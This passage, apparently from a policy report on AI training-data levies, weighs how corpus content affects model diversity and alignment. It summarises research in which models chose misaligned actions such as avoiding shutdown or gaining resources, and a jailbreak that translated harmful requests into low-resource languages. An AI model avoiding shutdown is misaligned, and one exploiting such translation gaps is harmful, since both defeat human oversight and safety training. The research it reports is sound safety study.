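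Suppose a crawler would otherwise collect 90 articles from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites. If it obeyed opt-outs at these rates, it would collect 36 from reputable sites and about nine from misinformation sites, whose share would double from 10 to 20 per cent. This is a worst case, because many of the sites exclude only some crawlers, and developers can filter out unreliable sites or buy licences from reputable ones. A levy that kept reputable news in the corpus would prevent the shift, but filtering could prevent much of it at lower cost.

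Ending opt-outs might, however, make the corpus slightly less diverse by language, even as it added more kinds of publisher. *Apertus* (2025) reports that applying opt-outs retroactively to the model's training data removed more English text than text in other languages, so ending them would bring back mostly English.

Asking permission can also affect who is in the data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out that people who agree to AI training may differ systematically from those who refuse, and that a notice about training may change how people behave. They studied data from people's behaviour, not published works, but a fund that covers only people who sign up could have a similar bias towards creators who know about it and are comfortable with AI.

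### How training texts affect a model's behaviour

More varied data can make a model worse. The clearest test is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who trained language models from scratch and changed only what the training texts said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and went through about 550 billion tokens of text. There were four versions:

- one trained on ordinary web text;
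- one without most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines;
- one with extra texts in which AI systems behave badly, making up about 1 per cent of the training data;
- one with about the same amount of text in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they had written extra training texts about similar situations. They kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether any effect carried over to new topics.

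| Training data | Misaligned choices, familiar topics | Misaligned choices, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the models received the same further training in how to behave as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on familiar topics, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

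This is strong evidence that the contents of a corpus can affect alignment. However, the models were much smaller than today's leading models and only picked between two written answers. A model that picks the right answer may still act badly in a longer task.

The results give little support to a levy. Removing text improved behaviour, although the filter took out more than 9 per cent of the initial training data, including novels and news reports that a fund would pay for. If many science-fiction writers opted out, a model's alignment might improve slightly. The most effective change was adding good examples written by other language models, which a developer could do without paying any author.

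Filtering has helped with other risks too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons before training models of the same size. The models resisted later attempts to teach them this knowledge far better than models with conventional safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

But removing everything unpleasant from the training data can make a model behave worse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that including some toxic text in the initial training made it easier to suppress toxic output afterwards, probably because the model had learned to recognise toxicity more clearly. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after further training, their model with added bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text.

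Alignment may need bad examples as well as good ones, in proportions the developer controls. A fund can help keep a wide range of material available, but the developer still has to choose what to use. Paying for each work in the corpus could interfere with that choice by giving the developer a reason to drop useful works to save money, or by giving creators a reason to object whenever a filter removed their work.

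### Safety in less-used languages

The link between diversity and alignment seems strongest for language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests by trying several of these languages, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. Several newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that a model can behave safely in one language and not in another.

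The fact that developers may do most of their safety training in English doesn't seem to fully explain why models are less safe in languages with little text. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried safety training in other languages and found that it worked well in those with plenty of text but made little difference in those with less. They concluded that the weakness comes from the initial training, when the model sees too little of a language to understand it well.

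This makes it plausible that more text in a small language would make a model safer for the people who speak it. It would also help the model understand local customs, laws and disagreements, which it needs to give them suitable advice. Neither study tested how much extra text would be enough, or whether people have to write it. A levy would help only if it increased the amount of text in the language, and a general levy that paid out money in proportion to volume would hardly do so.

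Peukert extends his model to a case in which European users prefer AI trained on European works. The stronger this preference, the stronger the argument for a royalty that pays for such works, even if the AI companies are foreign. He assumes the preference and doesn't estimate its strength.

### Distribution keys that reward variety

The distribution key determines whether a fund makes a corpus more varied. Suppose a fund has €36 million for 500,000 authors, as in the earlier example of a 5 per cent levy. Of these authors, 5,000 write in small languages and supply 0.2 per cent of the documents.

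| Distribution key | Author in a small language | Other author |
|---|---|---|
| By number of documents | €14.40 | €72.58 |
| Equal payment per author | €72.00 | €72.00 |
| By square root of each group's volume | €308.51 | €69.61 |
| 10% reserved for small languages, the rest split equally | €784.80 | €64.80 |

Payment by volume rewards the kinds of text that are already plentiful. It gives a writer in a small language a fifth of what other authors get, although one more page in that language probably improves a model more than one more page of English. Payment by sales or popularity would have a similar effect, since small languages have few readers.

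With the square-root key, a group that supplies 100 times as much text as another gets only ten times as much money. Developers of multilingual models often use a similar formula to decide how often to train on each language, so that English doesn't dominate. If a model trains on its Welsh texts five times and its English texts once, a fund could count each pass as a use and pay the Welsh authors more without reserving any money for them. The fund would need the developer's training records to count the passes.

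A reserved share is simpler and has a bigger effect. Here it costs every other author €7.20 and multiplies the payment to authors in small languages by almost 11. The fund would have to decide which languages count as small, and Irish, Catalan and Sorbian writers might all have good claims, even though the amount of text in each language is very different. In Europe, money set aside for projects instead of rightsholders would also have to stay within legal limits on cultural deductions.

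Higher payments also make mass-produced text more profitable, and a fund has few staff who could judge the quality of text in a small language. If badly generated or translated pages then entered the next corpus, the reserved share would make the model worse in the language it was supposed to help. A share for new authors has a similar problem, because it is easier to invent a new author than an established one. Grants for particular projects are safer, since someone has to read the application and check the work, but they give a committee power over what gets written.

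Even a generous reserve would add little to the text available in a language such as Dutch. If a 1,000-word article costs €100, the €3.6 million in the example would pay for 36,000 articles, or 36 million words. That is about 0.1 per cent of the Dutch text that GPT-NL's developers collected, and even that collection was not enough to make their model competitive. But in a language with only 50 million words online, the new articles would increase the amount of text by 72 per cent.

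Archives may offer better value. Peukert cites a 2010 estimate for the European Commission that clearing the rights to old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them. Owners are unknown or untraceable for about 13 per cent of in-copyright books in the EU, and for up to 95 per cent of newspapers from the early twentieth century. If scanning a page costs €1 and clearing it costs €20, €3.6 million pays for about 171,000 pages. If a statutory licence removed the need for clearance, the same money would pay for 3.6 million pages. The real saving would be smaller, because EU law already makes it easier for libraries and archives to use works that are no longer on sale. The licence would also have to cover the archive's scanning as well as the developer's training.

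Old newspapers would give a model a great deal of local history and language, along with the prejudices of their time. A developer would have to label the newspapers by date or filter them, and the archive's catalogue would help with both. In this case, good provenance records would contribute directly to alignment.

A fund might do more to make models behave safely in small languages by commissioning a small amount of suitable text than by paying a little for everything. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding 1 per cent of well-chosen text had a much larger effect than removing 9 per cent of the corpus. They used language models to write the text, which works in English but would be less reliable in a language those models handle poorly. Human writers and translators could supply the examples instead, and a few million euros would achieve more spent this way than in a fund that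 pays €72 to every author in Europe. Nobody has yet tried this with levy money, and the experiment was in English, so a pilot in two or three languages would be a sensible first step.
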